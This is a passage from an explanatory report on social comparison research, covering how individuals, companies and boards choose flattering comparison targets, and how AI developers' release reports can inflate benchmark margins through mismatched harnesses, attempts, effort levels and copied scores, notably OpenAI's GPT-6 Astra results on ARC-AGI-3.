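| Self-verification | Confirmation of what they already believe about themselves | Whoever fits that belief |

Self-enhancement and self-verification are easy to confuse because both lead people with a high opinion of themselves to choose the same comparison target. The two motives lead to different choices when people have a low opinion of themselves. For example, a man who believes he is bad at mathematics may compare himself with a gifted colleague because the result will confirm this belief, even though it won't flatter him.

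One choice can also fit several motives. A tennis player who asks to see the match statistics of the woman ranked just above her may want to measure the gap, find out how a better player serves, confirm her belief that she is second-rate, or discover that she is nearly as good. An observer can't tell which from the choice alone. The best evidence comes from experiments that change something relevant to only one motive. When Wheeler and colleagues withheld the range of scores, participants needed to learn the scale, and many chose the score that would help them do so.

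### What the combined studies found

*A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) provides the most comprehensive evidence. A meta-analysis statistically combines results from many studies, and this one covers more than six decades of research and, according to Morina, 145 publications. Its co-author Ladd Wheeler also ran the 1966 experiment. The paper separates selection studies, in which participants choose a comparison target, from reaction studies, in which researchers assign a target and measure its effect.

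When participants faced no threat and could choose only between an upward and a downward target, they strongly preferred the upward one. Gerber and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias in this result, so the preference doesn't seem to come from journals favoring positive findings. They also found no evidence that downward comparison became the dominant choice when people were under threat.

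Later researchers disagree slightly about what this shows about threat. Morina writes that threat leads to more upward comparison, and Meyer, Zenses and Morina (2026), in *Social comparison threat and coping*, say that it amplifies the upward preference. Gerber and colleagues are more cautious in their own summary, saying only that downward choices didn't dominate. If eight in ten people chose an upward target when secure and six in ten did so after a failure, downward comparison would not dominate in either case, but threat would still have moved people in the direction that Wills predicted. The summary therefore rules out the strong form of his theory, in which most threatened people compare downward, but is consistent with a weaker one.

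The preference for comparing upward also became less clear when researchers added a lateral target, someone who had scored about the same as the participant. This suggests that experiments with only two options may exaggerate the preference. In those experiments, a participant who would most like to see an equal's score has to pick someone better or worse, and may pick the better person only because that score seems more useful. Festinger's emphasis on similarity fits this result better than a general desire to compare with superior people does.

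### The cost of looking up

Gerber and colleagues found that the most common reaction to a comparison, by far, is contrast, in which people rate themselves lower after comparing with someone better and higher after comparing with someone worse. If people compared mainly to feel good, they would therefore avoid comparing themselves with someone better. In studies that varied how participants stood relative to others, the estimated effects ranged from −0.75 to −0.65 for people's ratings of their ability and from −0.83 to −0.65 for their feelings, where negative values indicate contrast. For personal attributes that were new to participants, the effects ranged from −0.6 to −0.5 for ability and from −0.7 to −0.6 for feelings. The opposite reaction, in which people see themselves as more like the person they compare with, was very weak even when researchers had encouraged them to look for similarities.

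These effect sizes measure how people react to a target, not how strongly they prefer an upward target when they can choose. The effect on feelings is also less certain than the effect on ratings of ability. Meyer and colleagues point out that in the same meta-analysis's controlled experiments, exposure to a target changed people's perceived ability and satisfaction with their performance but had no consistent average effect on their feelings or behaviour.

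People who compare themselves upward more often on social media also tend to feel worse. *“Looking up” linked to feeling down*, a meta-analysis of upward comparison online, reports an average correlation of −0.31 with wellbeing across 15 results and −0.25 with self-esteem across 25. However, a correlation can't show whether the comparisons lowered people's self-esteem or whether people with low self-esteem look at successful people more often.

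People tend to compare themselves with those who do better, even though this usually makes them feel worse about themselves, and Gerber and colleagues treat that choice as an unresolved puzzle. The desire for accuracy and self-improvement explains it more easily than self-enhancement does, because a slightly better performer can show people both where they stand and what to work on. If self-enhancement governed the choice, most people would compare themselves with those who do worse, and threatened people would do so most of all.

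Self-enhancement could still play a part. Wheeler's participants may have compared themselves with someone better because they hoped to find that they were almost as good, and then been disappointed by the result. The meta-analysis therefore counts against a simple rule that people choose inferior targets to feel better, but self-esteem may still influence whom they choose.

### Other ways to protect a good opinion of oneself

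People can also flatter themselves when the comparison target is fixed. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined studies of the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate oneself above an average peer, and found that it is robust. It is larger for personality traits than abilities, and for positive traits than negative ones. Since everyone compares themselves with the average peer, the bias comes from how they rate themselves and that peer, not from choosing a weak target. The effect correlates moderately with self-esteem (0.34) and life satisfaction (0.33).

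Someone who does badly in a comparison can also decide that it doesn't matter. Meyer and colleagues gave 129 students at the University of Münster a memory task that involved saying whether a green circle was in the same position as two pictures earlier. The researchers told the students that the task strongly predicted academic success and gave them false feedback on how they compared with earlier participants. A coloured bar fell to light red for 67 students, meaning they had done better than only 20% of earlier participants, and rose to light green for the other 62.

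The students who saw the red bar reported a larger increase in negative feelings. They also said that doing well on the task and improving at similar tasks were less important to them. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they chose to do the task again. None of the students could choose a target, so the experiment doesn't show whom they would have picked, but it does illustrate how an unflattering target can lead people to care less about the test. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses or analysis plan in advance and describe the work as a first test of their model, so the findings need replication.

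### How far these findings extend

In most selection experiments, participants are satisfying their own curiosity. They see one score, don't have to show it to anyone, and gain nothing by persuading others that it is the right comparison. Experiments with managers and companies are better evidence about people who must account for their performance to others. Even within psychology, the 1969 study found that the prospect of meeting the comparison person changed whom people chose.

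Morina points out a more basic difficulty, that asking to see someone's score isn't the same as comparing oneself with that person. One participant may ask out of curiosity about the test. Another may decline because the comparison would hurt, and researchers would record no interest in comparison even though it influenced the decision. Other selection methods have the same problem. In one, researchers tell participants that they are about to receive an electric shock and let them choose whom to wait with. Someone who chooses a calm person may want to compare fears, or may just want calm company.

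The rank-order experiment also presents every target as someone better or worse. In *Agency and Communion in Social Comparison*, Locke (2020) divides social motives into agentic ones (getting ahead) and communal ones (getting along with others), and holds that motives and comparisons shape each other. A ranking suits agentic motives better than communal ones. Two colleagues, for example, may compare their tastes in music or their political views to find out what they have in common. By giving people a ranking, researchers may have made competition look like a larger part of comparison than it is.

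### Comparing with one's own past

In 1977, Stuart Albert proposed a theory of temporal comparison, in which people judge their present selves against their past selves rather than against other people. According to Morina's summary, Albert expected people to prefer comparisons with their recent past. He also thought that remembering a less able self could improve people's view of themselves, and that remembering a more able one could worsen it.

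Later work by Anne Wilson and Michael Ross, published in 2000, found that people compared themselves with a worse past self more often than with a better one, and imagined a better future self more often than a worse one. In two-option experiments where the targets are other people, most participants compare upward. The finding about future selves fits that pattern, but the finding about past selves reverses it. In 2001, Wilson and Ross reported that people judged their distant past selves more negatively than their present selves.

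Wilson and Ross argue that people disparage their earlier selves, which makes their present selves look better. But a low rating of a past self isn't enough to show this, because people often do improve. A woman who says she wrote badly at 15 is probably right. Her rating is evidence of disparagement if it is lower than her writing deserved, or lower than the rating she gave herself at the time.

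People can flatter themselves with accurate memories by choosing which past date to compare with. Suppose a runner took 50 minutes to finish ten kilometres five years ago, 44 minutes last year and 45 minutes this year. He is five minutes faster than he was five years ago but a minute slower than last year. Last year's time is more useful for judging whether his current training is working, and the older time for judging what he has achieved since he began. He could have an honest reason to pick either, but only the older one lets him say that he is getting faster.

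Albert's expectation that people prefer to compare themselves with the recent past fits accuracy-seeking, while judging the distant past more harshly fits self-enhancement. There is too little evidence to tell which motive usually prevails. Morina describes research on temporal comparison as scarce and notes that psychologists have studied comparisons with other people far more than any other kind.

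People also compare one of their own abilities with another. In a 2001 experiment that Morina describes, students who received good feedback in mathematics lowered their opinion of their verbal ability, and students who received bad feedback raised it, although they received no feedback on verbal ability. The effect does not appear between subjects that students see as similar, such as mathematics and physics.

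## How organizations choose whom to compare themselves with

Managers compare their companies with others for many of the same reasons that people compare themselves with each other, but the choice of comparison has greater consequences. A chief executive who believes the company is doing well will probably keep its strategy. One who can persuade shareholders that it is doing well may also keep the job and get a pay rise.

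According to performance feedback theory, the standard account in organization research, managers judge results against a reference point, usually the company's own past performance or that of similar companies. A shortfall prompts them to look for the problem and change something. A manager who can choose the reference point can therefore make a failure count as a success without improving anything.

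A public comparison can serve a different purpose from a private one. A manager who privately compares her company with a weak one misleads only herself, but a board that publishes the comparison may know exactly how its company is doing and pick the weak one to influence shareholders. Findings about private evaluation may therefore not hold for AI developers' release reports, which are public.

### Experiments with an imaginary company

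*Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance* (Audia, Brion and Greve, 2015) reports two role-playing experiments on how people privately choose comparison organizations. Participants played the chief executive of a fictitious company, Allied Waste Industries, and read about its background and performance. They chose which organizations to compare it with. According to IESE Business School's summary of the research, *To promote change, take off the rose-colored glasses* (2016), the options were organizations that were more similar to Allied Waste and performed better, and organizations that were less similar and performed worse. The researchers also measured whether participants thought the company was failing and whether they wanted to change it.

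In the first experiment, participants generally compared Allied Waste with the similar, better-performing organizations. Those who learned that Allied Waste was performing badly were more likely to choose the dissimilar, worse-performing ones, though only a minority did. These flattering comparisons made participants less likely to see the company as failing and less inclined to change it.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a leading questionnaire and an exercise to put participants in a self-enhancement or self-assessment mindset without their knowledge. Those in the self-enhancement mindset were more likely to choose organizations that performed worse and were less similar, and to ignore evidence that the strategy needed to change. This is stronger evidence about motive than the first experiment, where news of poor performance could have affected participants in several ways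 at once.

Participants didn't have to report their evaluations to anyone, so a wish to impress an audience cannot easily explain the results. A search for accuracy cannot easily explain why someone would choose the flattering option, because it was also the less informative one. Those who chose the other option, a similar organization that performed better, may have wanted an accurate assessment or a good example to learn from. The pairing also leaves out a close competitor that is doing worse, a choice real managers often have.

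### Choosing the measure instead of the company

Managers can also protect a good opinion of their performance by changing which measure they care about. Audia and Brion (2006), in *Reluctant to change*, asked 89 undergraduates to play the general manager of a radio station. The students learned that the most important measure of success was the station's share of all listeners, and that the time each listener spent tuned in mattered less. Each measure had either risen well above a stated benchmark or fallen well below it. The students then decided how much of the station's programming to change:

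| Share of listeners (more important) | Listening time (less important) | Average share of programming changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 56% |
| Low | High | 38% |
| High | Low | 31% |
| High | High | 21% |

When the station's share was low, good news about listening time reduced the average change by 18 percentage points. When its share was high, bad news about listening time increased the change by only 10 points, which was not statistically significant. Audia and Brion conclude that students took the less important measure into account only when it made the station look better.

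The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because a standard test did not find that the 18-point effect was significantly larger than the 10-point one. Audia and Brion respond that this test is poor at detecting the pattern they predicted, but each group had only 21 to 24 students. Two other results support their interpretation. Among students with a low share and high listening time, 71% raised the importance they gave to listening time, compared with 50% of the others. The effect of good news about listening time was also concentrated among students who, several days earlier, had rated themselves especially favourably against their peers.

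Audia and Brion found a similar pattern in 88 yearly observations of eight American makers of hard disk drives, an industry in which revenue growth mattered more than profitability. Among companies whose revenue growth had fallen from the previous year, those whose profitability had improved were an estimated 35% less likely to introduce new products than those whose profitability had also fallen. Executives at the companies with improved profitability may have been protecting their image, but a profitable company may also have good reasons not to rush out a new product. Performance predicted product launches better when the researchers compared it with the company's own previous year than with the average of the other companies. The researchers infer that executives paid more attention to their own company's past than to competitors.

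They also expect self-enhancement to be at least as strong when there are more measures, because managers then have more ways to interpret a mixed result. Their example is a 2004 interview in which a journalist asked Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, why a takeover threat and a flagging share price should not lead to a change of leadership. Eisner pointed to the company's theme parks, sports network, balance sheet and cash flow, and said Disney's position had never been stronger.

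In 2012, Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia proposed a theory of when self-enhancement displaces learning. Poor results threaten managers' view of themselves as competent, and managers may respond by protecting that view instead of trying to solve the problem. They can revise the standard after seeing the results, for example by giving more weight to a measure on which they did well. If they then judge the results satisfactory, they see no failure to learn from. Participants in both Allied Waste experiments were more inclined to flattering interpretations when results were poor, which fits the theory. But flattering targets were not the usual choice under threat, either in these experiments or in the meta-analysis of individuals' choices.

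### Hotels that choose their own competitors

Luger (2023), in *Who Depends on Why*, studied how hotels choose which other hotels to compare themselves with. STR, which collects data on the American hotel industry, lets a hotel select a group of other hotels and buy figures on their performance. Outsiders can't see the selection. Luger followed 432 hotels in New York, Nashville and Detroit from 2016 to 2019, and each tracked about five others on average.

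The hotels did not systematically choose weaker competitors. Those they selected earned an average of $1.60 less per available room, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hotels were more likely to change their comparison group after their revenue per room had diverged, in either direction, from its previous level or from the group's average. Luger's explanation is that unexpected results leave managers unsure how good their hotel is, so they look for more informative comparisons. Managers of an economy hotel learn little from finding that it earns less than a luxury hotel, because the gap may reflect only the difference in class. After diverging from their group's average, hotels chose groups with a larger share of hotels in their own class, mainly by dropping hotels from other classes.

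The direction of the changes helps to distinguish accuracy-seeking from self-enhancement. Hotels that did worse than their comparison group moved towards weaker competitors, which either motive could explain. But hotels that did better moved towards stronger competitors, which would make little sense if managers only wanted to look good. Luger also found no difference between hotels run by their owners and hotels run by outside managers, who might want to impress the owner. When new rules on short-term rentals such as Airbnb's created uncertainty for cheaper hotels, those hotels changed their comparison groups more than expensive hotels did.

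A comparison chosen for accuracy can still make an organization look better. If a hotel that earns $100 per room replaces competitors that earn $130 with more similar ones that earn $105, its shortfall drops from $30 to $5, although its own revenue has not changed. Even if the manager wanted a more informative comparison, anyone who saw only the two shortfalls would conclude that the hotel was catching up. The managers Luger interviewed valued having the same comparison over time. They seldom changed their groups, but when they did, they changed about four hotels on average.

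Companies may also compare themselves with others to improve. *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives* (2023), a meta-analysis of 99 studies, distinguishes comparisons with relevant organizations, which suit self-assessment, from comparisons with the highest performers, which suit self-improvement. Companies' responses to their results, such as taking risks or innovating, differed between the two kinds of comparison, especially when they performed above the reference point. However, Luger points out that researchers in this field have usually inferred a company's comparison group from its industry or location, because they could rarely observe the group its managers chose. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that the comparison group matters than that companies chose it for a particular motive.

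### Comparisons that companies publish

Luger considers an audience crucial to self-enhancement, whereas Audia and colleagues found self-enhancement without one. They disagree partly because they define the motive differently. Luger defines it as wanting to present oneself in a positive light, while Audia and Brion define it as wanting to see oneself positively. A company that publishes its results may have both motives for choosing a flattering comparison.

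American law has made many of these public choices easy to study. In 1992, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's financial markets, began requiring boards to justify their chief executive's pay to shareholders by comparing the company's performance with that of a peer group the board could select. In *Self-serving behavior in managers' discretionary information disclosure decisions*, Lewellen, Park and Ro (1996) examined the share-return comparisons that companies had to publish. They found that the industry, peer-company and market benchmarks managers chose had returns that were too low on average, which made the companies' shares appear to have done better than they had.

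Boards chose peer companies partly for information and partly to protect themselves. *Industry categories and the politics of the comparable firm in CEO compensation* (Porac, Wade and Pollock, 1999) studied 280 large companies in 1993 and found that boards mostly chose peers from the company's main industry. They were more likely to look outside it when the company had performed poorly, the industry had performed well, the chief executive was highly paid, or shareholders were powerful and active. Audia and Brion add that the peers from outside the industry tended to be weaker performers.

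Most boards left themselves little room for this. University of Illinois' *Poor-performing firms tend to keep high CEO pay from stockholders* (1998), a press release about the same research, reports that 47% used a widely accepted industry index and 28% combined two or more published indices. The 24% that assembled their own list of companies tended to write less about how they had made the comparison.

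The finding about active shareholders surprised the researchers, because the SEC had expected informed shareholders to prevent abuses. Boards that anticipate criticism may put more effort into finding a comparison that will deflect it. But activists may also be drawn to companies with poor results and high pay, so the correlation doesn't prove that pressure from shareholders made boards more selective.

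Investors and analysts prefer reference groups created by independent bodies, according to *CEO Power and Nonconforming Reference Group Selection* (Audia, Rousseau and Brion, 2022). A company that assembles its own group may therefore arouse suspicion. IESE Business School reports that an earlier version of this research, based on annual reports, found that dominant chief executives are especially prone to choosing favourable comparisons.

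### When the flattering peer is the one who earns more

Boards also use peer companies to decide how much to pay a chief executive. In this case, higher-paying peers are convenient, because a board can present $9 million as modest if the peers pay $10 million.

*Inside the black box* (Faulkender and Yang, 2010) recounts an extreme example from the New York Stock Exchange. While Richard Grasso was chairman, the exchange compared its executives' pay with pay at financial institutions many times its size, and with no other stock exchange. Grasso's $187 million pay package later caused a public outcry. The exchange had one argument for its choice, which was that senior executives moved between it and some of those institutions.

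Faulkender and Yang examined 657 companies that named the peers they used to benchmark executive pay, after the SEC began requiring this disclosure in 2006. Within a company's own industry, the median chief executive earned $6.2 million at companies chosen as peers and $4.5 million at companies not chosen. Outside the industry, the gap was wider, at $7.2 million against $4.9 million. Part of the gap arises because companies choose peers similar to themselves in size and prominence. After accounting for this similarity, industry, the chief executive's responsibilities and the movement of executives between companies, Faulkender and Yang found that higher chief executive pay made a company more likely to be chosen.

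Self-interest is a plausible reason, because the preference for highly paid peers was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board or had been in the job longer, and where directors were busy with other boards. Boards may be less able to resist their chief executive in these conditions. Other economists attribute this choice of peers to competition for talented managers. Faulkender himself told the R.H. Smith School of Business (2009) that the gaming "could be much more egregious", since companies also seem to choose peers of similar size.

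The direction of the bias depends on what the comparison is meant to justify. A board may want to compare its company with poor performers when reporting share returns, and with high-paying companies when justifying pay. Upward and downward comparisons can therefore both be self-serving, and an observer has to know what claim a comparison supports before judging whether it is flattering.

### Applying the research to AI developers

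These findings suggest that AI developers' release reports may tend to contain flattering comparisons. Organizations sometimes choose flattering comparison targets, and AI developers make the same kind of choice when they decide which models to show in a report. They also have similar incentives, since they want customers and investors to think well of their models.

Good evidence shows that organizations sometimes, but not always, choose flattering targets. Most participants in the Allied Waste experiments chose the informative option, and the hotels showed no general preference for weaker competitors. Those choices were private, however, which weakens any argument from them that AI developers normally make honest comparisons. The studies of share returns and pay are closer to a release report because companies had to justify themselves to others, and both found a bias toward flattering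 targets on average. They cover large American companies under particular disclosure rules, so their estimates of the size of that bias can't be applied to AI developers.

Developers may not choose models for a release report's table in the same way that boards choose companies to compare share returns with. Timing, refusals and lack of access can keep a rival's model out of a table, but they don't stop a board from getting another company's share returns. A large table can also include several comparisons, some of them unfavourable, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra.

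Bias can affect the choice of peers even when practical constraints also do. Industry and size explain much of how boards choose the companies they compare executive pay with, but Faulkender and Yang found that a company's executive pay still affected whether boards chose it after accounting for both. A comparable study of AI developers would test whether they are less likely to include a rival's model when it scores high, after accounting for its release date, price and availability.

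A developer that publishes a long table still has discretion over what to emphasize. Adding rivals makes it harder to hide a stronger model, but adding tests gives the developer more results to choose from for the headline. This is the ambiguity that Audia and Brion describe. The developer can present coding as the measure that matters if its model leads there, and office work if it doesn't.

The incentives are also only partly comparable. A chief executive gains personally from a high-paying peer group, while a developer's gain depends on what it is trying to show. A developer benefits from weak rivals when it wants to sell a model as the best available, but it may prefer a stronger model when it wants to show that its own is not too dangerous to release. Anthropic did this when it cited Claude Opus 5.5 in its risk assessment of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

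A lesser-known developer may even want to be compared with the strongest rivals and lose narrowly, because appearing beside them suggests that it belongs among the leaders. Economists have similarly proposed that companies compare a new chief executive's pay with that of highly paid peers to signal that the executive is very able.

These cases don't refute the argument, but they change its conclusion to say that developers have reason to choose whichever comparison model supports their claim, which is not always a weaker one. This version is more plausible but easier to misuse, because a critic could call a weak rival flattering because the new model wins and a strong rival flattering because it makes the new model look important. To test the argument fairly, a researcher would have to identify the report's claim and then decide which comparison would favour it, before looking at the models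 the developer chose.

### Whether rivals and outside testers prevent flattering comparisons

A developer also has to consider who will check its table. Rivals with higher scores have a commercial reason to publish them, outside testers such as Artificial Analysis may report results on launch day, and customers can try the model themselves. If an omission is easy to expose, the lost credibility may outweigh the publicity gained.

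Pay disclosure provides a partial test of this objection. Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, followed the peer groups of 763 non-financial companies for four years. Most boards had picked their first-year groups before the SEC announced in August 2006 that companies would have to name their peers, so those groups show roughly how companies chose when they did not expect outsiders to see the list. If publicity discouraged biased choices, the preference for highly paid peers should have weakened afterwards.

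The bias in peer groups persisted after the rule and, if anything, grew. Companies added peers with better-paid chief executives and dropped peers with worse-paid ones. Both before and after the rule, companies that received significant shareholder complaints about pay had more biased peer groups than other companies, and shareholder resolutions brought no improvement. The rule also let boards see which peers other companies had chosen, which may have encouraged some boards to copy the practice.

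Monitoring still seemed to matter. The bias increased at companies where institutional investors, such as pension funds, held few shares, but not where they held many. It also increased at companies with large boards or busy directors. Publishing a list may do little unless someone has the time, skill and power to act on it. The study has weaknesses as a test of disclosure, because the rule applied to all the companies at once, leaving no comparison group, and the four years included a severe recession.

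AI developers face one check that these boards did not, because a developer whose better model is left out of a rival's table can advertise the missing score. A company named as a pay peer gains little by exposing another company's biased list. This check should work best for capability tests that anyone can run. It is much weaker for safety tests that a developer keeps private, because rivals and outside testers can't run them. Even on public tests, a correction may not reach everyone who read the original announcement.

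The timing of the check may matter as well. Audia and Brion suggest that people judge themselves more realistically when they expect scrutiny before they act, and become more defensive when they face it after something has gone wrong, but they did not test this. If they are right, a developer that expects an outsider to examine its comparisons before publication has a reason to choose ones it can defend. A developer that is criticized only after the launch has more reason to justify the choices it has already made.

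## When two models' scores are comparable

A developer can choose the right comparison model and still test it unfairly. Suppose a company gives its new model four attempts at each question and the strongest rival only one. The gap between their scores then reflects both the difference between the models and the effect of the three extra attempts, and readers can't separate the two.

Two models' scores are comparable if the models took the same test and any differences in test conditions are appropriate for the claim the scores are meant to support. A company claiming that its product will serve customers better can run each model with its own developer's software, because customers will use that software too. If the company claims instead that its model reasons better, it needs to run both models with the same software.

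### Conditions that change a score

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, isolated the effect of a condition that few readers would think to check. They tested four models on Tau2-Bench, in which the model under test works as a customer service agent and a second AI model plays the customer. They kept the tasks, tools, grader and number of attempts the same and changed only the model playing the customer. These are the success rates on the retail tasks:

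| Model playing the customer | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6% | 74.8% | 73.7% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% | 80.7% | 75.7% | 86.4% |

GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points solely because Sonnet 5 played the customer instead of Sonnet 4. An earlier version of Rufus-Air, the researchers' own model, came first with every customer, but its lead over GLM-4.5-Air fell from 12.1 points with Sonnet 4 to 5.9 with Sonnet 5. Comparing scores obtained with different customers would be much more misleading. Rufus-Air led Nemotron-3-Super by 0.9 points with Sonnet 4 and by 0.2 with Sonnet 5, but comparing Rufus-Air's Sonnet 5 score with Nemotron-3-Super's Sonnet 4 score would give Rufus-Air a lead of 18.4. On the airline tasks, though, which model came first depended on the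 customer.

The harness and its tools can matter nearly as much. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, accuracy fell by 10.7 points when Chang and colleagues switched off a scratchpad in which the model records its findings. Another developer, Sarvam, reported its model's score on a mathematics competition as "88.3 (96.7)" in a row labelled as allowing tools, without explaining which figure was which. Chang and colleagues had to guess that 88.3 was the score without tools.

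Testers may also give a model standing instructions before the task begins. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message with instructions to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and write clean code. OpenAI says the message resembles one in its Codex product and that it did not optimize the wording for the test. It mentions the message only for Astra. If the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the test without it, the message may explain part of Astra's lead, which was 3.9 points on one version of the test and 5.8 on the other. Even with the message, Astra did not outscore Claude Fable 5 on either version.

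Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are the highest at any effort level. This favors models tested at more levels than their rivals, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose a model is tested at six levels, its true score is the same at each, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the six scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average, while the score of a rival tested at one level will not be inflated in this way.

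Extra attempts raise scores more directly. On SRE-Bench, the test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. Astra's lead is 32.1 points with one attempt each and 30.5 with four each, but it would be 43.3 if Astra had four attempts and Sol had one. Readers can't correct for such a mismatch by calculating Sol's four-attempt score from its one-attempt score. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance on every attempt at every task, it would solve 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴, or about 96%, within four attempts. Its actual score was far lower because it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

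Time limits can affect which of two models ranks higher when their scores are close. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit on ExploitGym, a hacking test, for Astra and Sol, and says this made little difference because both are fast. The change probably doesn't matter for Astra, which scored 12 points above the best Claude score. But Sol scored 30.3% and the model in the Fable 5.1 column scored 30.4%, so even a tiny effect could change their order.

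A tester also has to decide what to do when a model refuses to answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 medical questions, gets 60 right and refuses the other 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if the tester drops those questions. If a second model answers the 20 and gets half of them right, the score is 70%. OpenAI scored Claude Fable 5.1 this last way on HealthBench Professional, with Claude Opus 5 as the second model, so the resulting 58.1% is the two models' combined score. It falls between Opus 5's 56.4% and the older Fable 5's 60.9%, so readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 itself is worse than Fable 5 at answering clinicians' questions.

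The choice of grader can also affect whether scores are comparable. For the same test, OpenAI says it followed the intended procedure and graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4. Using one grader for every model keeps the standard constant, but a grader may favour answers written in the style of its own developer's models. Anthropic's Petri comparison guarded against this better by averaging the scores given by models from three companies.

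Finally, two models' scores may come from different versions of a test with the same name. The Claude scores that OpenAI reports for BenchCAD, the design test, come from a version that Anthropic changed in three ways. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra and Sol ran on that version too, so Astra's 11.6-point lead over Fable 5.1 may be too large or too small. For OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, OpenAI rejected the changes in Anthropic's system card and used Claude scores from the official version. Either choice may be reasonable, but readers can't assume that OpenAI handles every test the same way.

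### Copied scores and rerun scores

A developer that wants to report a rival's score can copy a published one or rerun the test on the rival's model. Copying takes little work, and if the score comes from the rival's own report, the rival had good reason to test its model well. But the test conditions behind a copied score may not match the developer's own.

Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. Chang and colleagues found three scores for one version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on the same mathematics competition, ranging from 89.5% to 92.9%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.3% on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, in a report by the chip company NVIDIA, but 45.3% on the leaderboard run by the test's owner. The owner changed the grader and 54 of the questions in February 2026, which may account for much of the gap.

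A large lead over a copied score can therefore be meaningless. On the retail tasks, the final Rufus-Air model scores 85.3%, 22.7 points above Qwen3.5's 62.6%. Chang and colleagues copied Qwen3.5's score from a report that doesn't name the model playing the customer. Changing the customer model alone moved another model's score by 23.7 points, so Rufus-Air and Qwen3.5 might be equally good. Chang and colleagues mark the best score only among the four models they tested themselves, describe the six copied columns as reference points, and leave out any score reported without the version of the test.

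Rerunning a rival's model lets a developer keep the conditions the same, but the developer may not know which settings suit that model and has no commercial reason to find them. Equal conditions can also favour the tester. Chang and colleagues ran most of their tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) in the harness in which they had trained Rufus-Air. The other models had presumably not been trained in it. Anyone rerunning a rival's commercial model also has to accept whatever safeguards its developer applies.

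A score may change after publication. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five results. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI gave Astra's score as 97.6%, which puts its lead at 9.8, 19.6 and 14.6 points respectively. OpenAI told Fortune that most test results vary by a few points with the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That explanation is plausible for small changes but less convincing for a drop of almost ten points.

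### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well if it finishes levels in about as few actions as a person would. In its announcement, OpenAI reports scores of 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's Astra in two harnesses. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for managing long tasks. For Astra, these features preserve its private reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra's best score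 was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

OpenAI therefore printed Astra's Provider Adapter score. TNW reports that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Opus 5's score, 30.16%, without naming the harness, but it was almost certainly the Standard harness or an earlier form of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's official scores that summer used a common method without developers' special settings. NVIDIA, which later built its own software around Opus 5, also calls the 30% a "model baseline".

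The margin between Astra and Opus 5 can then be calculated in several ways:

| Comparison | Astra | Opus 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OpenAI printed it | 99.9% | 30.2% | 69.7 points |
| Standard harness, Astra at its best effort level | 62.7% | 30.2% | 32.5 points |
| Standard harness, both at "high" effort | 54.8% | 30.2% | 24.6 points |

More than half of the printed margin comes from the change of harness. The last row is included because ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort, whereas it ran Astra at six levels. Even that match is approximate, since two companies can mean different amounts of computing by "high". Astra leads in every row, but the printed margin is at least twice as large as the margins in the closer comparisons.

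The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. In the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, with the lowest score when effort was set to none. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters on this benchmark.

The printed comparison with Sol has the same problem. Astra leads by 92.1 points as printed, but by 54.9 when both models use the Standard harness. OpenAI had good reason to know that Sol's 7.8% understated what it could do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's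 score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. About five weeks later, OpenAI printed Astra's score with those settings and Sol's without them.

OpenAI couldn't simply have printed the 38.3% instead, because that score covers only the public games. Those seem to be easier for Sol than the unpublished games used for the official scores. In ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially. The July claim, reported by The Decoder, that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2% is also doubtful, because the two models used different harnesses and apparently played different games.

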